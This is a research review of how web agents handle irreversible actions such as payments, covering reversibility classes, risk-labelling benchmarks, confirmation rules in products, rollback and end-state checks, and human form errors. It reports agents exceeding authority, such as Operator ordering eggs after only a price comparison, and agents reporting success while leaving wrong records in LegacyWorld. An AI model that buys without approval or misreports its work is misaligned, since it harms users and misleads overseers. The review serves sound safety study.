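The harm an agent does by pressing "Pay now" without thinking depends on whether anyone can undo the payment, which is rarely a simple yes or no. Suppose an airline gives a full refund for 24 hours after purchase, then charges $60 to cancel, and refunds nothing in the last week before departure. If an agent books a flight for 3 April instead of 4 March and notices within the hour, the user loses a few minutes. If the user finds out at the airport on 4 March, they have to pay the $60 fee and buy a new ticket.

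Shops have similar rules. A buyer may be able to return shoes within 30 days, but not if they were bought on sale. An agent can't learn these rules from the order button.

### Classes of reversibility

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a page, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, as when a user cancels a booked ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much. Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, better planning can't avoid the cost. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that the agent's planning has to improve before it acts.

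Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and attach a rule to each:

| Class | What recovery takes | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
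| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act on its own |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the user can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A hotel booking with free cancellation fails the last condition because the hotel has received the booking, so it belongs in R2, with a cancellation price of zero.

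Waghmare and Sufi designed the classes for software tools that agents call directly, so the sorting of ten web actions below is only an application of their definitions.

| Action | Class | What could change the class |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for flights | R0 | Little, on most sites |
| Changing the site's language | R1 | Little, on most sites |
| Adding an item to a cart | R1 | The shop reserves the item, so other buyers can't get it |
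| Booking a hotel room with free cancellation | R2, at no cost | The deadline passes |
| Buying a ticket with a cancellation fee | R2 | The last date for cancelling passes |
| Ordering shoes from a shop that accepts returns | R2 | The buyer wears them, or the return period ends |
| Changing an account's password | R3 | Little, because the scheme puts changes to credentials here |
| Buying a non-refundable ticket | R4 | The airline allows a short refund period, which makes it R2 |
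| Sending an email | R4 | The mail program holds it for a few seconds, which makes it R1 until then |
| Deleting an account | R4 | The site keeps the data for a month and lets the user restore it |

The two schemes classify the email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 because the recipient may already have read it. Both positions make sense, depending on what the email contains. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file.

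Even people who know a classification scheme well can disagree about how to classify an action. Sufi rated 148 tools with the help of suggestions from an AI system, and only 75 of the ratings matched the draft class in the project's list. Most of the others were higher than the draft class. One source of disagreement was how to treat outsiders who might have noticed a change.

An undo function may not fully reverse an action. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsent text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and none of the three restored it in a richer editor. In another test, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's mistake, but also removed everything someone else had added since.

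### Whether models recognise risky actions

An agent can't follow rules like these unless it can tell which class an action belongs to. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested a simpler version of this ability with 4,939 actions on 193 real websites in 22 subject areas. The model gets a page, a proposed action and written definitions of three risk levels, and has to pick one:

- **Safe** actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
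- **Low-risk** actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as logging out or adding an item to a cart.
- **High-risk** actions have significant or irreversible effects, or may affect other people. Examples are sending an email, posting a public review and scheduling a test drive.

Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that change something, and three reviewers checked their labels. To avoid doing harm, the annotators carried out an action only when they couldn't judge its risk otherwise. Many of the labels therefore record what a person expected to happen, not what happened. The dataset has 1,108 high-risk, 2,284 low-risk and 1,564 safe actions. (These add up to 17 more than the stated total.)

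Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 1,982 of the actions. The table compares it with GPT-4o, which had no special training. "High risk found" is the share of high-risk actions that the model labelled as such.

| Test actions | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, high risk found | Trained model, accuracy | Trained model, high risk found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 on little-visited sites | 48.3% | 24.0% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
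| 1,669 in subject areas absent from training | 60.6% | 39.0% | 75.2% | 66.8% |
| 650 on other sites absent from training | 50.2% | 47.5% | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| 495 on sites used in training | 59.4% | 42.0% | 86.7% | 83.2% |

The paper reports that GPT-4o had the best average of any untrained model, at 57.5%. But the reasoning model o3 averaged about 62% in one of its two set-ups, using the same method of counting each action equally. Both figures are modest, since always answering "low" would be right for 46% of the dataset. Training raised the small model's average from under 40% to 80.4%.

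The trained model seems to have improved by learning how the annotators distinguished the three levels, how common kinds of button behave, or both. The improvement can't have come mainly from learning facts about particular sites, because the model did about as well on sites it had never seen as on sites from its training data, and it also did well on the little-visited ones. It did worst in new subject areas.

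An 80% average would still be poor protection. In new subject areas, the trained model missed a third of the high-risk actions. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% too low for payments and legal commitments, because one risky action in 20 would pass without a warning.

The reasoning models were more accurate overall than similar models without extended reasoning, but they tended to miss more of the high-risk actions. The extra reasoning apparently led them to underestimate how serious some actions were.

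### The Checkout error

In one error that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent was about to click "Checkout" and the model labelled the click as high risk, although on that site it didn't place an order. The model apparently judged the word on the button without working out what pressing it would do. Another model treated an ordinary step in a US passport application as high risk, although nothing happens until the applicant presses "Submit".

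Both mistakes are overcautious and would only make the user answer an unnecessary question. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a model that judges buttons by their labels would let through a "Continue" button that completes a booking. GPT-4o missed more than half of the high-risk actions in every row of the table, so such mistakes must be common, but the error analysis doesn't describe any.

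Zheng and colleagues conclude that models don't understand how actions affect a page, and suggest adding a world model. Their example only partly supports this, because whether "Checkout" opens a form or charges a card at once depends on the site. Even a model that is generally good at predicting the effects of actions could get it wrong. The rest of the page may help, since a blank payment form suggests that the button isn't the last step.

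### Why a risk label is only a proxy

A model can label an action correctly in this test without predicting its outcome, although Zheng and colleagues describe the test as predicting outcomes. The word "Delete", for example, is enough to suggest high risk. A model can also correctly predict that a click will book a test drive but choose the wrong label, treating the booking as minor because the user can phone to cancel. Training on fewer than 2,000 examples produced a large gain, which suggests that some of the untrained models' errors came from unfamiliarity with the labelling rules.

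A better test would have the model predict what the site will charge, who will receive a message, and when the option to cancel will expire, then compare those predictions with what happens. No benchmark discussed here does this.

The models in that test are also old. *OSGuard* (2026) tested somewhat newer ones on a similar task, judging whether single actions by computer-use agents were unsafe, unrelated to the task or acceptable. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right 79.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 60.2% of the time and caught only 48% of the unsafe actions. Because the actions and classes differ from those of Zheng and colleagues, the scores can't be used to measure progress since GPT-4o. Still, recognising a risky action remained hard for some strong models of late 2025.

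### Knowing what will happen and knowing whether it is allowed

Even a perfect prediction leaves a question open. An agent may know that a click will charge $200 to the user's card without knowing whether the user agreed to that. Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, built a benchmark called SafeWebWorld to test the two separately. Each item contains the user's goal, a written policy, a page and a proposed action. The model predicts what the action will do, names the evidence that matters, and picks one of three decisions:

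- **Execute** if the policy permits the action as it stands.
- **Ask** if someone first has to settle what the user wants, or how far the agent's authority extends.
- **Block** if the policy prohibits the action, whatever the user might answer.

The critical points defined by Awadallah and colleagues cover roughly the same cases as "ask".

People rated 3,000 predictions from ten open models and found 86.1% of them plausible. But a plausible prediction can leave out the fact needed to decide whether to allow an action. In one example, an agent is about to install an update from an unverified source. The prediction "The update will be installed" is correct but doesn't help in deciding whether to allow the installation.

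The decisions were much worse than the predictions. The table covers 300 test items, 60 of which the model should execute. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Asked when it should (41 items) | Blocked when it should (199 items) | Executed when it should have asked or blocked (240 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 6 | 174 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 165 | 31 |
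| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 190 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 148 | 1 |
| WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B, a web world model | 0 | 199 | 0 |

The last model never asks questions, so it is close to useless for any task that requires one. It still looks perfectly safe when the only measure is the number of wrongly executed actions.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 but is probably not better at recognizing when it needs permission. Hu and colleagues warn that the commercial models ran with different instructions and settings, so the scores aren't a fair ranking. The low scores may also partly reflect how readily each model uses the word "ask" in this format. GPT-5.6's 27 wrongly executed actions are harder to attribute to the setup or the format, since they make up more than a tenth of the items on which it should have stopped.

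Training on the benchmark produced the clearest gap between identifying the relevant facts and making the right decision. After training, Llama-3.1-8B identified 88% of the decisive evidence, up from 23%, but it asked a question in only 0.5% of the cases that required one, down from 74%. Its internal scores for "ask" were still relatively higher in those cases, and a simple recalculation of the scores recovered most of the right decisions.

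Combining the scores of two trained models in this way gave an average of 96% across the three decisions on the full test. But the combined system failed a stricter check, for which Hu and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in three versions each, one for each decision. It got all three versions right in only about 9% of the scenarios, compared with 73% for the original, untrained Llama. The system had probably learned which topics usually go with which decision. On 160 items about transactions and permissions, it blocked only 9% of the actions it should have blocked, so the high average score is badly misleading for payments.

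### Execute, ask or block for the flight

For the flight to Boston on 4 March, the right decision on the payment page depends on the details:

| What the agent knows | Decision |
|---|---|
| The page shows 4 March, and the user has accepted a non-refundable fare | Execute |
| The page shows 4 March, but the fare is non-refundable and the user hasn't mentioned refunds | Ask |
| The page shows 3 April | Block, then go back and correct the date |
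| The page froze after the first press | Block a second press and open "My bookings" |

The second row is debatable, because someone who asks for the cheapest ticket may expect it to be non-refundable. An expected-cost calculation can help when the user's instructions leave room for doubt. Let p be the chance that the booking contains a mistake, L the loss if it does, q the chance that the user spots the mistake when asked, and c the cost of the interruption. Paying without asking has an expected cost of pL. Asking costs c, plus the loss from mistakes that the user overlooks, which is p(1 − q)L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

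p × q × L > c.

As an invented example, suppose the ticket costs $200, the agent makes a mistake in 5% of such bookings, the user spots 90% of mistakes, and answering takes $1 worth of the user's time.

- Execute: 0.05 × $200 = $10
- Ask: $1 + 0.05 × 0.10 × $200 = $2
- Block: perhaps $15, because the user has to book the flight alone

Asking is the cheapest option by a wide margin, even if the fare may rise while the agent waits for a reply. A 10% chance of a $50 increase adds $5 to the expected cost of asking, bringing it to $7.

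The airline's refund rules change the answer more than anything else. With the same q and c, the agent should ask whenever its chance of a mistake is above c / (qL):

| Refund rule | Loss from a mistake | Ask if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| Free cancellation, and someone notices in time | $2 of the user's time | 56% |
| Cancellation for $60 | $60 | 1.9% |
| No refund | $200 | 0.6% |

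An agent buying non-refundable tickets should ask the user first unless it gets more than 99 in 100 purchases right. Free cancellation helps only if someone notices the mistake before the deadline. If there is a 50% chance that no one does and the user has to pay the $60 fee, the average loss per mistake is $31, and the error rate above which the agent should ask falls to 3.6%.

The frozen page is an easier case. If there is a 50% chance that the first payment went through, pressing the button again has an expected cost of $100, while checking the list of bookings takes almost no effort.

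But the agent has to estimate p, and its estimate will be too low if it has typed the wrong date without noticing. The calculation also doesn't cover permission. If the user only asked the agent to compare prices, it has no authority to buy anything, however small the expected loss.

### Confirmation rules in current products

Companies that sell web agents mostly rely on asking the user for approval. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its Dots agents pay for things and is open to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The wallet gives the agent a payment token in place of the card details, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to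 be ‘safe and easy to use’*. OpenAI expects to let users hand over more of these decisions in time.

Other OpenAI products have had looser versions of the same rule. AARP reports that ChatGPT's agent mode asks before making a purchase or sending an email, and that OpenAI trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on AI products, quotes release notes from August 2026 in which OpenAI promises that ChatGPT Work will confirm before it completes a reservation or payment. Foma points out that the notes include no promise to list the details the agent has entered. This matters for the flight, because a request to approve a $200 payment to the right airline looks the same whether the agent entered 4 March or 3 April.

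A fingerprint check outside the model is more dependable than a rule that the model has to follow, because the payment can't go through without the fingerprint, even if the agent fails to request approval. But the check protects only payments made through the wallet. An agent could still send an email, delete a file or use a card that the airline has stored.

### Purchases that nobody approved

In the best-known failure of a confirmation rule, OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without the user's approval. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes how a columnist asked it to find cheap eggs nearby, and in under ten minutes it had ordered a dozen for delivery. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records a charge of $31.43 and notes that the user had asked only for a price comparison.

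Operator was supposed to ask before buying. It seems to have placed the order because it failed to keep track of what the user had authorised, though the public accounts don't show its reasoning. Poor prediction doesn't explain the order well, since an agent that places an order can presumably predict that it will buy something.

*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* collected similar complaints from 221 Reddit posts and 14 interviews. One agent ordered two items without telling the user. Others bought too much when the user hadn't given a quantity, or entered the word "example" as an address. Another, asked for flights on the 19th and 26th, selected the 18th and 27th. Because the researchers chose posts that described problems, the posts show what can go wrong but not how often.

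Luitel (2026) argues in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that Google's payment records don't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. According to The Star (2026), many people ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a separate cheap computer to keep it away from their data. This protects their files, but it doesn't stop the agent from making unwanted purchases with a card they have given it.

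### When the user stops reading

Some of the users interviewed about unintended consequences, however, found constant confirmation so slow that they might as well have done the task themselves. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs to estimate how often the rules would interrupt an agent. In 1,209 ordinary runs on simulated services, agents would have had to stop for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without stopping for approval.

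People may start approving such requests without reading them, which would lower q in the calculation above. If the user caught only 10% of mistakes instead of 90%, asking about the $200 ticket would avoid $1 in losses and cost $1 in time, so it would no longer be worth asking.

The alternative is to let agents judge when to ask, which they often do badly. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents had to act on records when it wasn't entirely clear which one the user meant. In runs where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, its final message mentioned the other matching record 63% of the time, when it was too late. Some agents also asked questions when nothing was in doubt. Several agents did take reversibility into account, acting more often when the user could undo the action. In one condition, the rate at which they acted rose by 21 to 44 points for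 four of the 13 agents.

Asking an agent to reconsider just before the last click helps a little. In *SEAM*, such questions reduced harmful bookings by 5.3 percentage points for agents that didn't reason before acting and by 11.5 for those that did. The questions helped much more when the fact that should have stopped the booking was on the site record the agent was viewing. Agents then answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of the harmful tasks, compared with 2% to 14% when they had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. A payment page that repeats the date, the refund rule and the user's original request might therefore help both the agent and the user.

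### Rollback, delay and checks of the end state

Three other safeguards rely less on the user's attention. They work at different times, so one may catch a mistake that another misses.

| Safeguard | Wrong date on a non-refundable ticket | Second press on a frozen payment page |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Works if the request shows the date and the user reads it | Works if the request mentions the earlier payment |
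| Rollback to an earlier page | Works before payment only | Leaves both charges in place |
| Delaying risky actions | Gives the agent more time to notice | Helps if the agent checks its bookings while it waits |
| Checking the end state | Finds the mistake after payment | Finds both tickets after payment |

*Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can return to any earlier page in one step. After each action, a model reviews the new page and decides whether to continue. If it decides not to, it picks an earlier page from the agent's history, and the harness reloads that page's address. With Llama-3.3-70B, rollback raised the success rate from 38.1% to 44.3% on WebVoyager and from 20.9% to 24.1% on Mind2Web-Live. With Qwen2.5-72B, the gains were between two and three percentage points.

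These are modest gains in finding things on websites, and they don't show that the agent can repair damage. Reloading an address restores a view of the site but doesn't undo changes to the data the site has stored. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible changes can make it impossible to go back.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) keeps the trial and error of tree search but makes the agent put off actions that may change something permanently. Before each action, the agent uses simple rules to estimate its risk. Pressing Enter or clicking a button counts as potentially destructive, unless the button has a harmless label such as "search" or "back". Clicking a link counts as safe. The agent tries safe actions early and keeps only its most promising destructive action in reserve.

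After each action, the harness checks the requests the browser sent to the site. A GET request normally just fetches a page, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. If the action changed something, the agent stops treating earlier pages as places it can return to and starts a new search from the current page. Before going back to a page, it replays the steps in a second tab and gives up if the page no longer matches its record.

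The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance as destructive. The false alarms are wasteful but fairly harmless, since the agent merely postpones those actions. Destructive actions that the rules miss matter more, and the 37% figure doesn't count them. If a site built its "Pay now" control as a link, the rules would treat it as safe, and the second check would detect the payment only after the site had charged the card. The rules classify a button largely by its type and label, which is the same weakness that led to the Checkout error.

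With GPT-4o, the full system completed 54.6% of WebArena, compared with 19.2% for the tree search by Koh and colleagues. Little of this gain seems to come from how the system handles destructive actions. Dihan and colleagues added its parts in stages on a subset of 155 tasks. Plain tree search solved 80 tasks, and the total stayed at 80 when they added both the handling of destructive actions and faster ways of returning to earlier pages. A better rule for choosing the next action then raised the total to 91, partly because it determined when a destructive action was worth taking. Since WebArena's checks can miss an extra purchase, the scores may understate the benefit of handling destructive actions.

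An agent also can't work out whether to buy the ticket by delaying the purchase. Payment is already the last step of the task, and an agent that has had the wrong date in mind all along will still have it in mind then.

**Checking the end state.** *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leave a system in order, whether or not they finish the task. It used 28 tasks in Windows programs, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records. An automated check compared the files and databases before and after each run. The table gives the number of tasks with each result when agents were given instructions written by experts.

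| Agent | Finished correctly | Failed without damage | Reported success, but left a wrong result | Failed and left damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 did no damage because it did almost nothing. It succeeded only once, probably because it was a poor match for the shared harness, since the same model does well on other benchmarks.

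Of the 24 runs with a bad result, 19 ended with the agent reporting success. In one of them, an agent added a new patient and returned a plausible record, but it had stored the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A user who trusted the report wouldn't have looked. (Some of the 19 involved only a wrong answer, with no lasting change to the system.)

Reintjes and colleagues repeated the test with instructions that a model had written from screen recordings. The agents failed more often with these less helpful instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished only 14 tasks correctly, but the number of bad results stayed the same for five of the six agents. Each agent tried each task only once, so small differences between agents mean little.

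Most benchmarks don't test for this kind of damage. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that several well-known ones count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, without checking whether anyone could trace and repair it later.

On a live site, an agent can open "My bookings" as soon as it has paid and compare the date and the number of tickets with the request. This takes the place of comparing the airline's database before and after the purchase, which nobody can do on a live site. How much the check helps depends on the refund rules. If the agent finds the April date within the airline's 24 hours, the user needs a cancellation and a second search. A day later, the same correction costs $60 more.

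## How people predict consequences on the web, and how agents differ

Chae and colleagues attribute people's better results on WebArena to their ability to foresee what an action will do. A customer who rereads the date before paying for a flight may be imagining a wasted ticket, or may check every date out of habit. If people did well mainly by noticing and correcting mistakes, agents would need a different remedy. The evidence suggests that people both foresee outcomes and correct mistakes, but that they foresee less than Chae and colleagues assume.

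### Trying out an action in the mind

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that people carry a model of the world in their heads and use it to predict events in three steps. They turn a situation into words, numbers or other symbols, reason from these to new symbols, and turn the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer can therefore discover that a bridge is too weak without building it and sending a train across.

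Craik described a mental "small-scale model" of reality and of one's own possible actions. With such a model, a person can try out several actions, choose the best and prepare for a situation before it arises. For example, a customer on a frozen payment page predicts that pressing "Pay now" again would mean being charged twice, and opens the list of bookings instead. WebDreamer's harness follows much the same procedure.

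A mental model doesn't have to look like the thing it represents. Craik's example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations as tides do. Similarly, a customer who couldn't describe an airline's confirmation page may still have a good model of paying if it includes the charge.

Craik offered this as a hypothesis and described the evidence from the nervous system as scanty. The theory explains how people could foresee the result of a click and why that would be useful, but not how often they do so while shopping.

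### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps between a person and a computer. The gulf of execution is between what the person wants and the actions the system offers. The gulf of evaluation is between what the system has done and the person's understanding of it.

A customer setting the date for a flight to Boston has to work out both how to enter it and whether the site has stored the right day. To choose 4 March, the customer has to find out that the calendar needs three presses of an arrow and then Apply. The field then shows 04/03/2027, which could mean 4 March or 3 April. A site that displays "Thursday 4 March" makes the date much easier to check.

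Foresight helps mostly with execution, because choosing an action requires some idea of what it will do. But an agent can know what an action will do and still fail to perform it, as when agents fail to resize a table column. Evaluation comes after the action, so it can prevent only later mistakes.

Hutchins and colleagues discuss interfaces that let people act directly on what they see. They quote Shneiderman's description of users taking small, quick, reversible steps, seeing the results at once, and changing direction if a step doesn't help. So a good interface lets people succeed by trial and error, the method Chae and colleagues criticise in agents.

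On much of an ordinary shopping site, people can correct mistakes without having predicted anything. Someone who picks the wrong filter, for example, sees the wrong shoes and removes the filter. People may look more far-sighted than they are because designers have made most mistakes visible and easy to undo. The payment button is an exception because its main effect happens outside the page and may be permanent, so the argument that people predict consequences has to rest largely on steps like that one.

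### Four people thinking aloud

For *Unveiling Disparities in Web Task Handling Between Human and Web Agent*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked four people to say what they were thinking as they did two tasks. One was to find the cheapest Lavazza Gran Aroma coffee capsule on Amazon, and the other was to find the title of a particular user's popular Reddit post from ten months earlier. Two participants knew the sites and the kind of task, and two didn't.

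The researchers sorted 156 statements into 39 codes and grouped the codes into 14 themes. The largest theme, with 41 statements, was discovering something about the task, the site or a flaw in the current plan. Planning had 24 statements, exploring had 16, and returning to an earlier point in the plan had nine. Only two statements described trying an action without knowing whether it would work.

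None of the 39 codes describes predicting what a particular action will do. We might expect one to if foresight were the main reason people succeed. However, people may make such predictions too quickly to mention them, and Son and colleagues asked about planning, action and reflection, not expectations. The tasks also involved looking things up, with no money at stake, so the study is weak evidence about payment pages. Still, it suggests that people can browse competently without much deliberate prediction.

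The participants clearly learned as they went along. Some of what they learned was about the task, such as that Lavazza sells several types of capsule. Even people who knew Amazon looked up the differences before choosing. They also learned about the sites, for example that Reddit uses "u/" to find a username. Participants who didn't know such things worked them out from the page's design, by intuition or by experimenting.

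When participants discovered that their plan was wrong, they went back to an earlier point in it. When they lacked a fact, they tended to keep the main plan and add a side plan to find that fact. This fits the view that agents lack site knowledge somewhat better than the view that they lack foresight, because the participants also started without some of the facts and learned them along the way.

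Son and colleagues compared the participants with the published design of ScreenAgent, rather than with an agent attempting the same two tasks. ScreenAgent looks at the screen before and after each action, then repeats the action, changes the plan or moves on. The participants also considered why a plan had failed and how new information differed from what they had believed. They explored functions they didn't yet need and pages that seemed irrelevant. Because the comparison involved only four people and a 2024 design, these differences are better treated as ideas to test than as facts about today's agents.

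Larger collections of human sessions also don't record what people expected their actions to do. For example, *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* describes how researchers completed 794 of WebArena's 812 tasks by hand and recorded the type of each action and the element it acted on.

### What people bring to the payment page

Someone who has lost money on a ticket can predict that clicking the booking button might lose them money, and they also care about avoiding that loss. A language model may have read thousands of complaints about non-refundable fares, but it doesn't pay for the ticket, so its caution has to come from training and instructions. Predicting harm may not be enough to stop an agent from causing it, since models in *SEAM* often confirmed bookings that they could recognise as harmful.

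People can predict what a site will do from conventions they learned on other sites. After using a dozen shops, a person expects a review page between clicking "Checkout" and being charged. These expectations take little effort and are usually right, but they can mislead. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people use mock websites that each contained one manipulative design, or dark pattern. One site made optional registration look compulsory. A participant who accepted this explained that some sites require an account before posting.

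Noticing that a page did not respond is evaluation, but it depends on having expected something. A customer who expects a confirmation page will find it odd if the page doesn't change. In the same study, one mock shop added an unwanted extra item to the cart, and 70% of the people working alone noticed and corrected it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed the duplicate but went on to checkout.

Tang and colleagues think the agents prioritized completing the task over any correction that took extra steps. The human figure comes from only about ten people, and each agent has only one recorded outcome for this design. Still, the agent's problem in that run wasn't a failure to see the result.

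Caution before clicking a final button depends partly on prediction. A person who always rereads an order before submitting it doesn't need to know what the site will do next, but does need to recognise the button that submits the order. If that button's label is misleading, the person may click it before rereading the order.

Asking someone is not prediction at all, although it usually requires a person to realise that they don't know. A customer can phone the airline about refunds. Some agents ask too. OpenAI's Operator stopped to consult the user on five of the 16 manipulative designs, and these happened to be the five on which people working alone did worst:

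| Design on which Operator stopped to ask | People who avoided it alone | People who avoided it while supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |

Tang and colleagues attribute the pauses to a safety policy that makes the agent ask before sensitive steps. This works even if the agent doesn't recognise the trick. In the supervised condition, people watched a recording of Operator and could let it continue or stop it. Across the 16 designs, they did better on ten, worse on two, and equally well on four that everyone had already avoided.

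However, people reported noticing manipulation less often when they supervised the agent, and some looked only at the product it had chosen. Part of their improvement came from stopping the agent when it behaved unexpectedly, for example when it failed to scroll through the terms, which they could do without identifying the manipulation.

### People also miss what they are agreeing to

Larger studies disagree about whether people resist manipulative designs better than agents. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), 200 people fell for the designs in 31.0% of tasks on generated sites and 33.4% of tasks with designs found on real sites. The agents fell for them more than 70% of the time. Manipulation also worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more.

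In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) found much less difference between people and agents. They added manipulative elements to 55 live websites and tested 29 people and five agents. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided more than 85% of attempts to shame them into a choice or impress them with fake popularity.

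The two studies used different sites, designs and agents, and any of these differences could explain why their results disagree. The participants in *SusBench* were young, well educated and frequent online shoppers, so if anything they should have done better than average. Even in the study where people did better, they fell for about a third of the designs.

Some of these failures are oversights rather than poor predictions. Someone who overlooks a ticked box for a $99.99 subscription never considers what it will do. Five participants in the study by Tang and colleagues described scanning pages for whatever stood out. Some agents in *SEAM* seem to have failed in a similar way.

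### How often people get forms wrong

People also make many errors on forms that aren't designed to mislead them. In *Working towards Usable Forms on the World Wide Web*, Bargas-Avila, Brenzikofer and colleagues (2011) had 172 people copy five dates into each of six types of date field. Every field that people typed into showed the required format.

| Way of entering the date | Wrong format | Wrong date | Average time |
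|---|---|---|---|
| Three typed fields | 18.5% | 3.0% | 3.7 seconds |
| One typed field, in three versions | 22.3% to 25.7% | 1.6% to 1.9% | 3.4 to 4.2 seconds |
| Three drop-down menus | 0% | 2.1% | 6.9 seconds |
| Pop-up calendar | 0% | 18.3% | 5.0 seconds |

People broke a visible format rule in about a fifth of their typed entries. Some of those errors would have been harmless, such as typing 4 where the form required 04. The calendar prevented format errors, but people who used it picked the wrong day nearly a fifth of the time.

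The experiment probably exaggerates the risk of a date error when booking a real flight. Bargas-Avila and colleagues told people to work as fast as possible, and mistakes had no consequences. One of the dates was 17 May 1957, which takes many clicks to reach in a calendar, whereas someone booking a March flight in December only has to move ahead three months. The results also can't show whether people or agents do better, because agents' scores on date controls come from different tasks without the same time pressure.

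In a larger study, *Comparison of Date Entry Methods*, 776 people each entered ten dates. Typing the date into three fields was the fastest method and the one people rated easiest, but it produced the most errors, while three drop-down menus produced the fewest. People's ratings of ease were therefore a poor guide to their accuracy.

In *Designing Usable Web Forms*, Seckler, Heinz and colleagues (2014) copied the registration forms of three German-language news sites and made a second version of each that followed 20 design guidelines. The 65 participants, all experienced internet users, submitted the original forms successfully on the first attempt in 41 of 97 cases (42%), and the improved forms in 76 of 98 (78%).

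Unstated format rules caused many of these failures. On one original form, they led to 17 initial errors, compared with only two on the improved version. This is in effect a substitution test on people, although the improved form also differed in other ways. People evidently can't foresee that a site will reject a password if the site doesn't show its requirements.

On another form, people resubmitted without correcting anything 14 times, often ignoring the error messages. Nobody did this on the improved version. An agent that presses the same button again after a failure seems less strange given this result.

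One of the 20 guidelines is to disable the submit button after the first click, so that people don't submit the same form several times. All three original forms broke this rule. Chae and colleagues present a double purchase on a frozen payment page as an agent's error, but web designers were already guarding against people making it.

### Guidelines that expect mistakes

The standards body W3C sets a similar rule in *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* (2008), part of its guidelines for making sites accessible to people with disabilities. The rule covers pages where a user makes a legal commitment, pays for something, changes or deletes stored data, or submits test answers. The site must do at least one of three things: let the user reverse the submission, check the data for input errors and let the user correct them, or let the user review and confirm everything before it becomes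 final.

W3C explains the rule with almost the same case as the flight to Boston, in which someone enters the wrong travel date and ends up with a ticket they can't exchange. Another example is a shop that shows the items, quantities, address and payment method before the customer confirms the order.

Since a site needs only one of the safeguards, it can meet the rule and still sell the wrong ticket. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)* defines an input error as information that the site doesn't accept, such as a missing field or a value outside the allowed range. The airline accepts 3 April as a date, so a check for input errors wouldn't catch it even if the customer meant another day. A review page could reveal the mistake, and a refund period would let the customer correct it.

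That second document describes a stricter, optional standard that extends the safeguards to every form a user has to submit. W3C's reason is that people with disabilities may be more likely to make mistakes or miss them. Government Digital Service's *3.3.4 Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data) (AA)*, written for the UK government, adds that the safeguards protect "indeed all users".

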